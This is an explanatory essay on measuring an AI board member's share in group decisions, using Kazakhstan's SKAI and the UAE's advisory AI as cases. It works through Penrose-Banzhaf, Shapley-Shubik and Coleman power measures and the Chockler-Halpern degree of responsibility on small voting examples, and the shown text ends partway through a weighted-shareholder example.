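# Measuring an AI's share in a group decision: voting power and degrees of responsibility

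## How can an AI take part in a group decision, and what would its share be?

Two bodies of theory offer ways to measure each member's share in a decision that a committee makes by vote. Power indices, which come from voting theory, use the voting rule to calculate how often a member could change the result. The best known are the Shapley-Shubik index and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility, which uses the votes already cast to measure how close a member came to changing the result. Neither approach requires the member to be a person, and a few public bodies have recently given seats to AI systems.

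### A voting seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board of directors. *Artificial Intelligence Joins Board of Directors at Samruk-Kazyna* (The Times of Central Asia, 2025) put its assets at about $81 billion. In October 2025 the fund presented an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a new director. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that the vote extends to strategic, financial and governance decisions. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, inside a closed network, and it can draw on the board's decisions since 2008.

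SKAI's first meeting followed within weeks. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, with purchases of 721 billion tenge over nine months. A secretary who had been given these figures could also have reported them, and the account does not describe a vote.

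SKAI does vote, according to Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, whom BAQ.KZ quoted in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). He told a government briefing in January 2026 that each meeting takes up three to seven questions. He put the number of meetings at six, which makes between 18 and 42 votes. SKAI issues a conclusion on each question and bases its decision on it. It voted in favour on practically all of the questions, as did the other directors.

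This evidence is thin because it is a summary from an official responsible for the fund's digital projects, with no count of votes. "Practically all" implies at least one exception, and Ospanov did not explain whether SKAI then opposed the motion or abstained, or what the humans did. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the annual report for 2025, confirms that SKAI attended six of the seven meetings after its election on 26 September, but does not give vote tallies. It is also unclear whether the human directors read SKAI's conclusions before they voted, which matters a good deal for estimating its influence.

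SKAI is one of the eight board members that the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reported in May 2026, though this has to be inferred from several notices. A departure on 25 September 2025 left the board with six members, according to KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI joined the next day. Another member joined on 20 December, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) gives the new total as eight, which is correct only if SKAI is counted. One director left in March 2026 and another joined in April, so the "eight people" in KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) must include SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of its 2025 sustainability report, lists the same eight. It also counts four independent directors, all of them human, so the fund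 no longer seems to treat SKAI as an independent director in the ordinary sense.

The seat's legal standing is weaker than the head-count suggests. In January 2026 TASS, in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, reported a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator to an association of minority shareholders. The regulator said that under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a director of such a company, whoever owns it. The association published the reply itself and had objected to the appointment from the start, but the passage it quotes is clear. The fund nevertheless kept SKAI on its list. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, which the fund owns, describes SKAI more cautiously as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The passage does not mention a vote, but this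 proves little because it is about the railway's owner and only touches on SKAI.

The count of eight may be out of date. Interfax reported in *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"* that in November 2026 a court ordered the arrest of Nurlan Zhakupov, who headed the fund's management and sat on its board, on suspicion of corruption. On 1 December, Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that a successor had been chosen and that President Tokayev had called for major reform of the fund. It is uncertain whether SKAI will keep its seat through that reform.

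### Advising and drafting

An AI can also belong to a group without having a vote. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The system is meant to support their decisions and supply immediate analyses.

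The plan appears to have gone ahead. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member on all these boards, and Middle East AI News's *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment on federal boards to January 2026. Neither explains how ministers use the advice. The advice may also reach some decisions only indirectly, because the Ministerial Development Council, now the AI and Development Council, is itself an adviser to the cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, it reviews policies and legislation and makes recommendations to the cabinet.

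In the remaining role, the AI drafts the text on which others vote. A drafter needs no seat. It affects the result through what it puts into the motion and what it leaves out, since members can only accept or reject the text unless they amend it. The Emirates also have an "AI-powered regulatory intelligence ecosystem", which Middle East AI News reports is meant to speed up law-making by as much as 70%. This is at most similar to drafting, since an AI could speed up law-making without writing the laws.

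One system can be voter, adviser and drafter at once. SKAI has a vote, and the Kazakh prime minister's office says it can generate recommendations on every agenda item. If directors see those recommendations in time, SKAI is also an adviser, and its advice could easily matter more than its vote. The fund's own plans focus on this supporting role. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes the spread of AI assistants across the group. The fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions two years from now, but the document has no comparable target for AI directors.

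### A committee with seven seats

Real boards have incomplete minutes and changing membership, so it helps to use one simple committee as an example throughout. It has seven members with one vote each, one of them an AI, and a motion passes with four yes votes. The example is plausible, since Samruk-Kazyna's board had seven seats for twelve weeks in the autumn of 2025 and decides by simple majority.

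The quota is the number of yes votes a motion needs to pass, here four. A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a motion, so any set of four or more members is one. Seven members can vote yes or no in 128 ways, and in half of these, 64, the yes voters form a winning coalition.

A vote is critical if changing it alone would have changed the result. Suppose the motion passes 4–3 with the AI in favour. Had the AI voted no, the motion would have failed with only three yes votes, so the AI's vote was critical. In a 5–2 vote, the same switch leaves four yes votes and the motion still passes. The AI's vote is critical exactly when the other six members split 3–3.

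"Had the AI voted no, the motion would have failed" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Counting is enough to check it here, because no vote depends on any other. Once votes do depend on one another, one needs a structural model: a set of variables, with equations that tell how each depends on the rest. For the plain committee the model has seven variables, v₁ to v₇, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and one equation for the result:

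the motion passes if v₁ + v₂ + … + v₇ ≥ 4.

We can test a counterfactual about the AI in seat seven by switching v₇ to its other value, keeping v₁ to v₆ unchanged, and recalculating the result.

Now suppose member 1 is a follower, a member whose vote depends on the AI's advice. Let a be the advice, with v₁ = a and v₇ = a, so that the follower and the AI both vote as the AI advises. The motion passes 5–2, with both of them in favour. If only the AI's vote changes, four yes votes remain and the motion still passes. If the AI's advice changes, both votes change, three yes votes remain, and the motion fails. The minutes would show 5–2 whether or not member 1 was a follower. They would not include the equation v₁ = a, and nobody can tell without it that the advice was decisive.

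### Four complete claims, or none

Two results on this committee show why a share is hard to define even when everyone votes independently. In the first, the motion passes 4–3. Each of the four yes votes was critical, so each of the four members can truthfully claim that the motion would have failed without them. If the AI voted yes, it can claim this as fully as the three humans can. Because each of the four fully made the difference, their claims can't be treated as shares that add up to one whole.

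Then the committee passes another motion 7–0. If any one member had voted no, six yes votes would have remained, two more than the quota, so no vote was critical. No member made a difference by the test that gave four winners a full claim each, yet the motion passed because members voted for it, and it would have failed if they had all voted no. The test also has the odd consequence that each supporter seems to do less as the number of supporters grows. Chockler and Halpern avoid these problems by counting how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became critical. In the 7–0 vote, the answer is three.

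By Ospanov's account, Samruk-Kazyna's board usually decides unanimously. In a unanimous vote of seven or eight directors, SKAI's vote cannot have been critical. SKAI may still have had influence, because unanimity can come about in different ways. The directors may have reached their view separately from SKAI, or they may have read its conclusions and followed them. The influence may also have run in the opposite direction, since a system that draws on seventeen years of the board's decisions could well end up agreeing with the board by repeating past patterns. Each of these possibilities calls for a different structural model, and a count of yes votes is consistent with all of them.

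The answer also depends on when one measures. Before a vote, only the rule is certain, so a measure taken then describes the seat: how often its vote would be critical across the ways the others might vote. It gives the AI the same figure before the 4–3 vote as before the 7–0 vote. A measure taken afterwards can use the actual votes and result, so it can give different figures for the two. On the Kazakh board, a measure taken before the vote gives SKAI the same figure as the prime minister, provided that each has one vote and the chairman has no casting vote. Anyone who finds that absurd is probably thinking of the prime minister's influence over the other directors, which is not part of the voting rule.

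### What "share" can mean

An AI's share in a decision can mean any of three things. The first is its capacity to affect results, which comes with its seat or role and exists before anyone votes. Power indices measure this capacity. The second is its causal part in a particular result, which the degree of responsibility measures, despite its name. The third is answerability, meaning who must explain the decision and who bears the consequences if it was a bad one. Answerability stays with people and organisations, whatever share a formula assigns to the AI.

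The Kazakh regulator wrote in its letter that an independent director must be a natural person with professional judgement and "personal and fiduciary responsibility", meaning a duty to act in the company's interest for which the director can be held to account, so having a vote is not enough. The fund applies a similar principle to human advisers. Its committees examine matters before the board decides, but according to the annual report, their existence does not exempt directors from responsibility for the board's decisions, so a director who merely followed the audit committee is still accountable for the vote.

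If SKAI had been one of four directors who approved a bad investment by 4–3, its vote would have been as critical as each of the other three. The shareholder, the government of Kazakhstan, could call those three in to explain themselves and could dismiss them. It could switch SKAI off, but SKAI has no money or reputation to lose, and a demand for an explanation would soon pass to whoever put SKAI on the board, which was the government itself.

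## How is voting power measured before anyone votes?

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a member's power by how often they end up on the winning side. In the seven-seat committee, the AI's vote matches the result in 84 of the 128 possible voting patterns. A member whose vote had no effect would still match the result in 64 of them, by luck. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting 1, which gives 2 × 84/128 − 1 = 0.3125 for the AI and 0 for the member whose vote has no effect. SKAI's record of voting with the rest of its board is a success rate of this kind, so it includes matches that are due to luck.

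Penrose also noticed that his number has a more direct meaning, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain. It is the probability that the member's vote is critical when every other member votes yes or no with equal probability, independently. For a committee of n members:

Penrose-Banzhaf measure = (combinations of the others' votes that make the member critical) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

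The other six members of the committee can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. They split 3–3 in 20 of these, so the AI's measure is 20/64 = 0.3125, the same as every other member's.

Few people had read Penrose, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. He wanted only to compare members with one another, so the Banzhaf index divides each member's measure by the committee's total, which here gives 0.3125 ÷ 2.1875 = 1/7.

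In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index, based on the order in which members join the yes side one at a time. The member who turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal, and the Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all orderings in which a given member is pivotal. Seven members have 7! = 5,040 orderings. The fourth to join is always pivotal, and the AI comes fourth in 720 orderings, so its index is 720/5,040 = 1/7.

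For rules with unequal members it is easier to count coalitions than orderings. Kurz (2018), in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*, gives the usual formula:

Shapley-Shubik index = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

The sum runs over every losing coalition S that would win if the member joined, and |S| is the number of members in S. The factorials count the orders in which the members of S come before the pivotal member and the rest come after. In the seven-seat committee, S must have three members. There are 20 such sets, and each contributes 3! × 3!/7! = 1/140, so the total is again 1/7.

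### A probability and a share

Each ordering has exactly one pivotal member, so a committee's Shapley-Shubik values always sum to 1. Penrose-Banzhaf values have no fixed sum, because a vote can have several critical members or none. For the seven-seat committee they sum to 2.1875, which is the average number of critical members per vote. Of the 128 possible voting patterns, 70 split 4–3 one way or the other, each with four critical members, and 70 × 4/128 = 2.1875.

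Adding up members' Penrose-Banzhaf values does not give the voting power of a group. The values of four seats in the committee sum to 1.25, but a probability cannot exceed 1. If the four always voted together, they would decide every vote, and the bloc's value would be 1. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, trace much of the confusion in the field to people treating influence as additive.

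A member's share of voting power doesn't show how much power the member has. If the committee switches to unanimity, the AI's vote is critical only when all six others vote yes, in 1 case out of 64, yet its Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices are both still 1/7. Both indices can even rise while power falls. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of Ireland, whose Banzhaf index in the European Community's Council of Ministers rose when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Ireland's chance of casting a critical vote had fallen, but most of the other old members had lost more.

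Shapley and Shubik derived their index from bargaining theory, in which the winning side receives a fixed prize and divides it by prior agreement. The index estimates the share of the prize a member can expect. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most committees have no prize to divide, because they only pass or reject a motion, and the consequences fall on everyone. His objection is convincing for a board that approves investments, and more so for an AI director, which has no use for a prize. Felsenthal and Machover go further and suggest that the Shapley-Shubik index may have to be abandoned entirely as a measure of voting power.

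### What each one assumes about votes

The Shapley-Shubik index also makes sense without the prize. In a 1982 chapter, *Power indices in politics*, the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that both formulas give the probability of a critical vote, under different assumptions about how votes arise.

His independence assumption gives each member a separate probability of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Before anyone knows the draws, each vote is equivalent to a fair coin toss, and the result is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Under his homogeneity assumption, all members share a single draw, p, which can be thought of as the general appeal of the motion. Given p, the other six members split 3–3 with probability 20p³(1 − p)³, and the average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 20 × 1/140 = 1/7. This is lower than the 0.3125 under independence because members who share p tend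 to vote the same way, so fewer votes are close.

The assumption about how the other voters behave can greatly change the result. Suppose one shareholder has 400 of a company's 1,000 votes, 600 others have one vote each, and a motion needs 501. The large shareholder is critical whenever between 101 and 500 of the small ones vote yes. If each small shareholder tosses a coin, about 300 vote yes, the number is almost always within that range, and the large shareholder's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is practically 1. If they all vote yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every number of yes votes from 0 to 600 is equally likely, and the large shareholder is critical in 400 cases out of 601, or about two thirds. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Dennis Leech in which the Banzhaf index agreed better than the Shapley-Shubik index with expert judgement about large shareholders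 in real companies.

The Shapley-Shubik index can also be derived from a roll-call model that Kurz describes, in which members are called in random order and each votes yes with the same fixed probability. The index is the probability that a given member's vote settles the result, whatever that fixed probability is. A member can settle a result without being able to reverse it. In a 7–0 roll call, the fourth voter settles the matter, but no single member could have reversed it afterwards. Most boards vote by a show of hands or not at all, so their members have no voting order. Felsenthal and Machover consider the queue of voters highly unrealistic and deny that the index rests on it.

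For an AI with an ordinary seat, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure shows how often its vote could change the result, which is usually what people want to know. The Shapley-Shubik index measures the same thing if we assume that motions differ in their general appeal, a reasonable assumption for a boardroom.

### Weight is not power

A weighted voting rule is usually written with the quota first and then each member's votes, so the seven-seat committee, where every member has one vote, is [4; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Suppose the rule is instead [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and the AI holds one of the one-vote seats, which gives it a sixteenth of all votes. Its vote is critical only if the other members cast exactly ten yes votes, which happens only when the six-vote member and the other four one-vote members vote yes and the five-vote member votes no. The AI is therefore critical in 1 of 64 cases, compared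 with 20 of 64 when every member had one vote.

The five-vote member is critical in 31 of 64 cases, so it has five times the votes of a one-vote member but 31 times the chance of being critical. The six-vote member is critical in 33 cases. It also holds a veto, because the other members have only ten votes together, too few to pass a proposal.

A member can have a vote that never affects the outcome. Kurz points out that [7; 5, 4, 3, 1] is the same rule as [2; 1, 1, 1, 0], because any two of the three larger members win and the fourth never matters. The founders of the European Economic Community made this mistake with Luxembourg. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers needed 12 votes to pass a decision, and its members had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. Luxembourg's single vote could be critical only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them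 had an even number.

A board can also grant a veto openly. Suppose a motion in the seven-seat committee needs four yes votes, including the AI's. The AI is critical whenever at least three of the six humans vote yes, which happens in 42 of 64 cases. Each human is critical in 10 of 64, half as many as before. The AI is pivotal whenever it comes fourth or later in an ordering, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 4/7.

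| Rule and member | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal seats, four yes votes needed: each member | 0.313 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Seven equal seats, unanimity: each member | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Seven seats, AI has a veto: the AI | 0.656 | 0.412 | 0.571 |
| Seven seats, AI has a veto: each human | 0.156 | 0.098 | 0.071 |
| [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]: six-vote member | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.524 |
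| [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]: five-vote member | 0.484 | 0.449 | 0.357 |
| [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]: each one-vote member | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The indices differ unless all members are equal. For example, an AI with a veto has 41% of the power by one index and 57% by the other, so any report of an AI's "share of power" should include which index was used.

### Blocking a motion and carrying one

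Under unanimity, a member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.016, which makes the member look almost powerless. Yet every member can stop any motion. The measure is low because it lumps together two abilities that Coleman separated in 1971:

- The power to prevent action is the probability that a member's vote is critical, given that the motion passes.
- The power to initiate action is the probability that it is critical, given that the motion fails.

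Under simple majority with seven seats, the two are equal because a motion passes exactly half the time. They differ on a board with eight seats, the size of Samruk-Kazyna's in 2026. If a tied motion fails, passing one takes five yes votes, so a member is critical when exactly four of the other seven vote yes. This happens in 35 of 128 cases (0.273).

The eight members can vote in 256 ways, of which 93 pass the motion and 163 defeat it. The AI's yes vote is critical in 35 of the 93, when the motion passes 5–3 with its support. Its no vote is critical in 35 of the 163, when the board ties 4–4 with the AI opposed. Its power to prevent action is therefore 35/93 = 0.376, and its power to initiate action is 35/163 = 0.215. Compared with a board of seven, the eighth seat gives every member more power to block a motion and less power to carry one.

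| Rule and member | Chance that a motion passes | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats, majority: each member | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Eight seats, ties fail: each member | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.215 |
| Seven seats, AI has a veto: the AI | 0.328 | 1 | 0.488 |
| Seven seats, AI has a veto: each human | 0.328 | 0.238 | 0.116 |
| Seven seats, unanimity: each member | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |

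The distinction matters in practice for an AI because a company might want it to be able to stop an unlawful contract but not to push through one that the humans dislike. Requiring unanimity comes close to this, but it gives everyone a veto. Giving only the AI a veto lets it block any motion, but also raises its power to initiate action from 0.313 to 0.488, because when the AI is the only obstacle to a motion, the motion passes if the AI changes its vote.

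The rule for breaking ties also affects voting power. If the chair of the eight-seat board has a casting vote, the chair is critical when the other seven members split 4–3 in either direction, which happens in 70 of 128 cases. Every other member is critical in 30 cases, down from 35 without the casting vote. An AI director on such a board would have one ordinary vote, as the chair does, but less than half the chair's voting power.

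### Larger bodies

With seven members, one can list all the cases by hand. The list doubles with each new member, so for each seat in a body of 30 there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations of the other members' votes. A computer can check that many, but not all the combinations for a body of 100.

For weighted rules, dynamic programming is much faster because it counts how many combinations reach each total instead of listing them. For example, the one-vote AI under [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] is critical only when the other members' votes total 10. The table starts with one way of reaching a total of 0. Adding the six-vote member gives one way each of reaching 0 and 6, and adding the five-vote member gives one way each of reaching 0, 5, 6 and 11. After the other four one-vote members are added, the table has one way of reaching 10, so the AI has a single critical case. The work grows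 with the number of members times the quota. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the table must also record how many members each combination contains.

This works well for councils but badly for shareholder meetings, where votes can run into the billions and the table grows with them. For those, it is more practical to sample by simulating many random votes, or random orderings, and counting how often the member is critical or pivotal. With 10,000 simulated votes, the estimate for a member of the seven-seat committee will be within 0.01 of the true 0.3125 about 95% of the time. Estimates for weak members have a larger relative error. With the same sample, the margin of error for the AI with a 1-in-64 chance is about a sixth of the value.

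No known method computes voting power both exactly and quickly for every weighted voting rule. The problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a broad class of counting problems. This limit applies to the worst case, and exact calculation is practical for a group as small as a board of directors.

### Do real votes look like coin tosses?

The most serious objection to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is that it assumes people vote at random, and they do not. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on election results. If n voters tossed coins, the winning margin, as a proportion of the vote, would typically be proportional to 1/√n. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so if voters tossed coins, its margins would typically be about a sixth as large as Vermont's.

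Elections in large electorates are hardly closer than elections in small ones. Across the states in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent relating the winning margin, as a share of the vote, to the number of voters n was −0.16, compared with the −0.5 predicted by the coin-toss model. The exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections for American state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections. The chance of casting a decisive vote therefore falls roughly as 1/n, not 1/√n as the model predicts, so the model overstates the power of voters in large states.

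Gelman and colleagues also found that the model fails because votes are correlated. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's results to a national average of 50%, and randomly reassigned the districts to states. This removed the national, regional and state swings that move many voters in the same direction. The exponent in the reshuffled data was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts.

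These results concern electorates of thousands or millions, and they do not give a corrected figure for a committee of seven. Votes in a committee could easily be correlated too, since directors read the same papers, hear the same presentation, and may all have read the same AI's advice. Even without correlation, the measure can be far off if members usually vote yes. If each of the six humans independently votes yes 90% of the time, they split 3–3 with probability 20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1.5%, whereas the measure gives 31%.

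The standard indices can also underestimate power. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examined votes on LiquidFeedback, an online platform where members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to one another. Some people came to hold many votes, and they had more power than the standard indices predicted. Versions of the indices that accounted for the observed approval rates were more accurate, and one closely predicted the measured power.

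Some evidence supports the standard indices. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in supervised online chat rooms in which two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But the experiment was designed to reduce or eliminate every political force except vote trading. It shows that the indices can work when the voting rule is nearly all that matters, so it doesn't refute criticism of their use in real politics.

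### The rule and the people

Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to describe the voting rule, not the people using it. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power with equality before the law, which is worth having even though it does not make people equally successful. Someone designing a voting rule should step behind a "veil of ignorance" and disregard what the present members want, because the rule will outlast them. The measure also provides a benchmark for comparing a member's formal power with their actual influence, and the gap between the two shows how much persuasion, alliances and habit matter.

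This answers the complaint that the measure ignores particular people, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about correlation. Gelman and colleagues accept that a rule should not depend on passing political preferences, and they do not think Utah should get extra votes for having one-sided elections. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same standing and still have correlated votes, and if votes are correlated wherever anyone has looked, a general model ought to include that. I find no good answer to this in the defence, at least when the aim is to predict how much influence a member will have. The coin-toss model is still a reasonable starting point for comparing two members under one rule, or the same seat under two rules.

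### An AI whose votes can be tested in advance

The veil of ignorance treats a practical limit as an advantage, since nobody can have a human director vote on a thousand hypothetical motions before the first meeting. But a company could give an AI every proposal from the past ten years and record how it votes. For that one seat, the recorded votes would be a better guide than a coin toss. Coleman wrote that the assumption of equally likely votes suits the analysis of formal rules but is no basis for prediction once more is known about the members.

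The test results would not change the AI's own figure, because whether a vote is critical depends only on how the others vote, as the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2008) points out in *Groups Can Make a Difference*. An AI that approves everything is critical as often as one that rejects everything, provided that the humans vote the same way in both cases. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, build this into their definition, under which a member is decisive when the others' preferences leave that member able to bring about either a yes or a no. They argue that this overcomes the division between formal and actual power, but applying it to a real board still requires knowing what the other members prefer.

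The tests do change the humans' power, because a predictable AI vote changes how many human votes a motion needs. When the six humans each vote yes 90% of the time, the AI's vote is critical in 1.5% of cases, however it votes. If tests show that the AI always votes yes, a motion needs only three of the six humans, and each human's vote is critical in 0.8% of cases. If the AI always votes no, a motion needs four, and each human's vote is critical in 7.3% of cases.

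Test data can also overstate an AI's voting power when its votes are correlated with those of other members. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the probability that a motion passes when the voter says yes, minus the probability that it passes when the voter says no. If votes are independent, this difference equals the probability that the voter's vote is critical. But if an AI has learned from old minutes to vote exactly as a unanimous board does, motions pass whenever it votes yes and fail whenever it votes no. The difference is then 1, the same as for a dictator, even though the AI's vote is never critical.

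The defence of the measure therefore applies to an AI's seat but not to the particular system occupying it. A board deciding whether to create the seat or give it a veto should use the formal voting-power figures, since an update could replace the tested model before the next meeting. A board that wants to know how much the current system will matter needs evidence about its human members, especially whether they vote independently of the AI.

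Even perfect evidence would give an odd result for a board that nearly always agrees. Beisbart discusses an example by George Wilmers in which five members decide by majority and 3–2 votes never occur. No member could ever change the result alone, so every member has zero power, the same difficulty as with the committee's 7–0 vote. Beisbart proposes measuring how often a member could change the result together with one other member, with two others, and so on. In a 4–1 vote, two members of the majority could have reversed the result together, and in a 5–0 vote it would have taken three.

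## How is responsibility measured after the votes are cast?

In law, the most common test of whether an act caused an injury is the but-for test, under which the act was a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume (Halpern 2014, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*). When the test is applied to a vote, the causes are exactly the critical votes, so there are four when the seven-seat committee passes a motion 4–3 and none when it passes one 7–0.

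Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with the same problem in an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. They observe that people may call the cause of such a victory "diffuse", but this doesn't help anyone who wants to know what one particular voter did.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already proposed a fix in 2001. They apply the but-for test under a contingency, a hypothetical change to what other people did. If three of the humans in the 7–0 vote had voted no, the motion would still have passed, but only by 4–3, and the AI's vote would have been critical. The AI's vote therefore counts as a cause, and so does every other yes vote. Almost anything could count as a cause if there were no limits on the contingencies, so most of the definition sets those limits.

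### Three conditions for a cause

The definition applies to a structural model M in a context u, the background facts that fix how everyone actually voted. The action under judgement is X = x, and φ stands for the result. For the AI in seat seven, X = x is v₇ = 1 and φ is "the motion passes". The notation [Y ← y] φ means that φ would hold if something set Y to the value y and the equations determined the rest. In the form that Chockler and Halpern printed, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

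- AC1: X = x and φ are both true, or (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2: The model's variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, for which some values x′ and w′ satisfy both of these:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z* stands for their actual values.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

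AC1 requires that the vote and the result both happened. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under the contingency w′, so changing the action must remove the result. AC2(b) requires the result to remain under w′ if the action is unchanged, which ensures that the contingency alone does not remove it. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from the cause, such as an unrelated event added to the AI's yes vote.

In the 7–0 vote, let W contain the votes of members 1, 2 and 3, and set them to no. If the AI also votes no, three yes votes remain and the motion fails, which satisfies (a). If the AI votes yes, there are four yes votes and the motion passes, which satisfies (b). Restoring the actual votes of members 4, 5 and 6 makes no difference, since those votes never changed. AC3 holds automatically for a single vote.

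Condition (b) is needed to keep votes on the losing side from counting as causes. Suppose the AI votes no and the motion passes 4–3. If two of the yes voters had voted no and the AI had voted yes, the motion would have failed with three votes, so (a) holds. But if those two had voted no and the AI had still voted no, the motion would also have failed, with two votes, so (b) does not hold. No other contingency satisfies both conditions, because an extra yes vote can never defeat a motion under this rule. The AI's no vote was therefore not a cause of the motion passing.

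### From cause to degree

So far, a vote either is a cause or is not, and a yes vote at 7–0 has the same status as one at 4–3. Chockler and Halpern separate the two cases by counting changes:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of variables in W that must differ from their actual values for AC2 to hold. If the action was not a cause, its degree is 0. When Mr. B wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When he wins 6–5, each of the six people who voted for him is critical and has degree 1. When he wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

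In the seven-seat committee, a motion that passes with y yes votes has y − 4 to spare, so k = y − 4.

| Result | Other votes that must change (k) | Each yes voter | Each no voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5–2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6–1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 7–0 | 3 | 1/4 | – |

If the motion fails, only the no voters have a positive degree of responsibility. With two yes votes and five no votes, for example, each no voter has degree 1/2 and each yes voter has 0.

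When a motion passes unanimously, SKAI's degree of responsibility is 1/4, whether seven or eight directors vote, provided that they vote independently and a tie defeats the motion. The prime minister's degree is also 1/4. If the AI in the seven-seat committee had a veto, its degree after a 7–0 vote would be 1, because its no vote alone would have stopped the motion. Each human's degree would still be 1/4.

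The degree of responsibility always lies between 0 and 1, but Halpern warns that it does not behave like a probability, so a degree of 1/4 does not mean a one-in-four chance. It also does not depend on what a member knew when voting. Chockler and Halpern account for that with a separate measure, the degree of blame.

For a board with equal votes, k can be read directly from the tally. In general, the calculation is believed to be harder than solving an NP-complete problem. Chockler and Halpern prove that it is complete for the class FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n], though an NP oracle is enough when every variable has only two values.

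### When the version of the definition matters

The conditions printed in the 2004 paper were already out of date. In a preprint also titled *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern credit them to Halpern and Pearl's 2001 paper, and Halpern and Pearl changed AC2(b) in the 2005 journal version. The change makes no difference for the seven-seat committee, but it can make a large difference when votes have unequal weights.

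Suppose five shareholders have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The first three vote yes and the other two vote no, so the motion passes with 70. If the first shareholder had voted no, the motion would have had 35 votes, and if the second had, 50. Either change would have defeated the motion, so both shareholders are critical and have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the third had voted no, the motion would still have passed with 55.

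For the third shareholder's vote to become critical, the others' yes votes must total between 36 and 50. The others hold 35, 20, 15 and 15 votes, and the only total they can form in that range is 50. There are two ways to reach it:

- 35 + 15, which takes two changes: the second shareholder switches to no, and the fourth or fifth switches to yes.
- 20 + 15 + 15, which takes three changes: the first shareholder switches to no, and the fourth and fifth both switch to yes.

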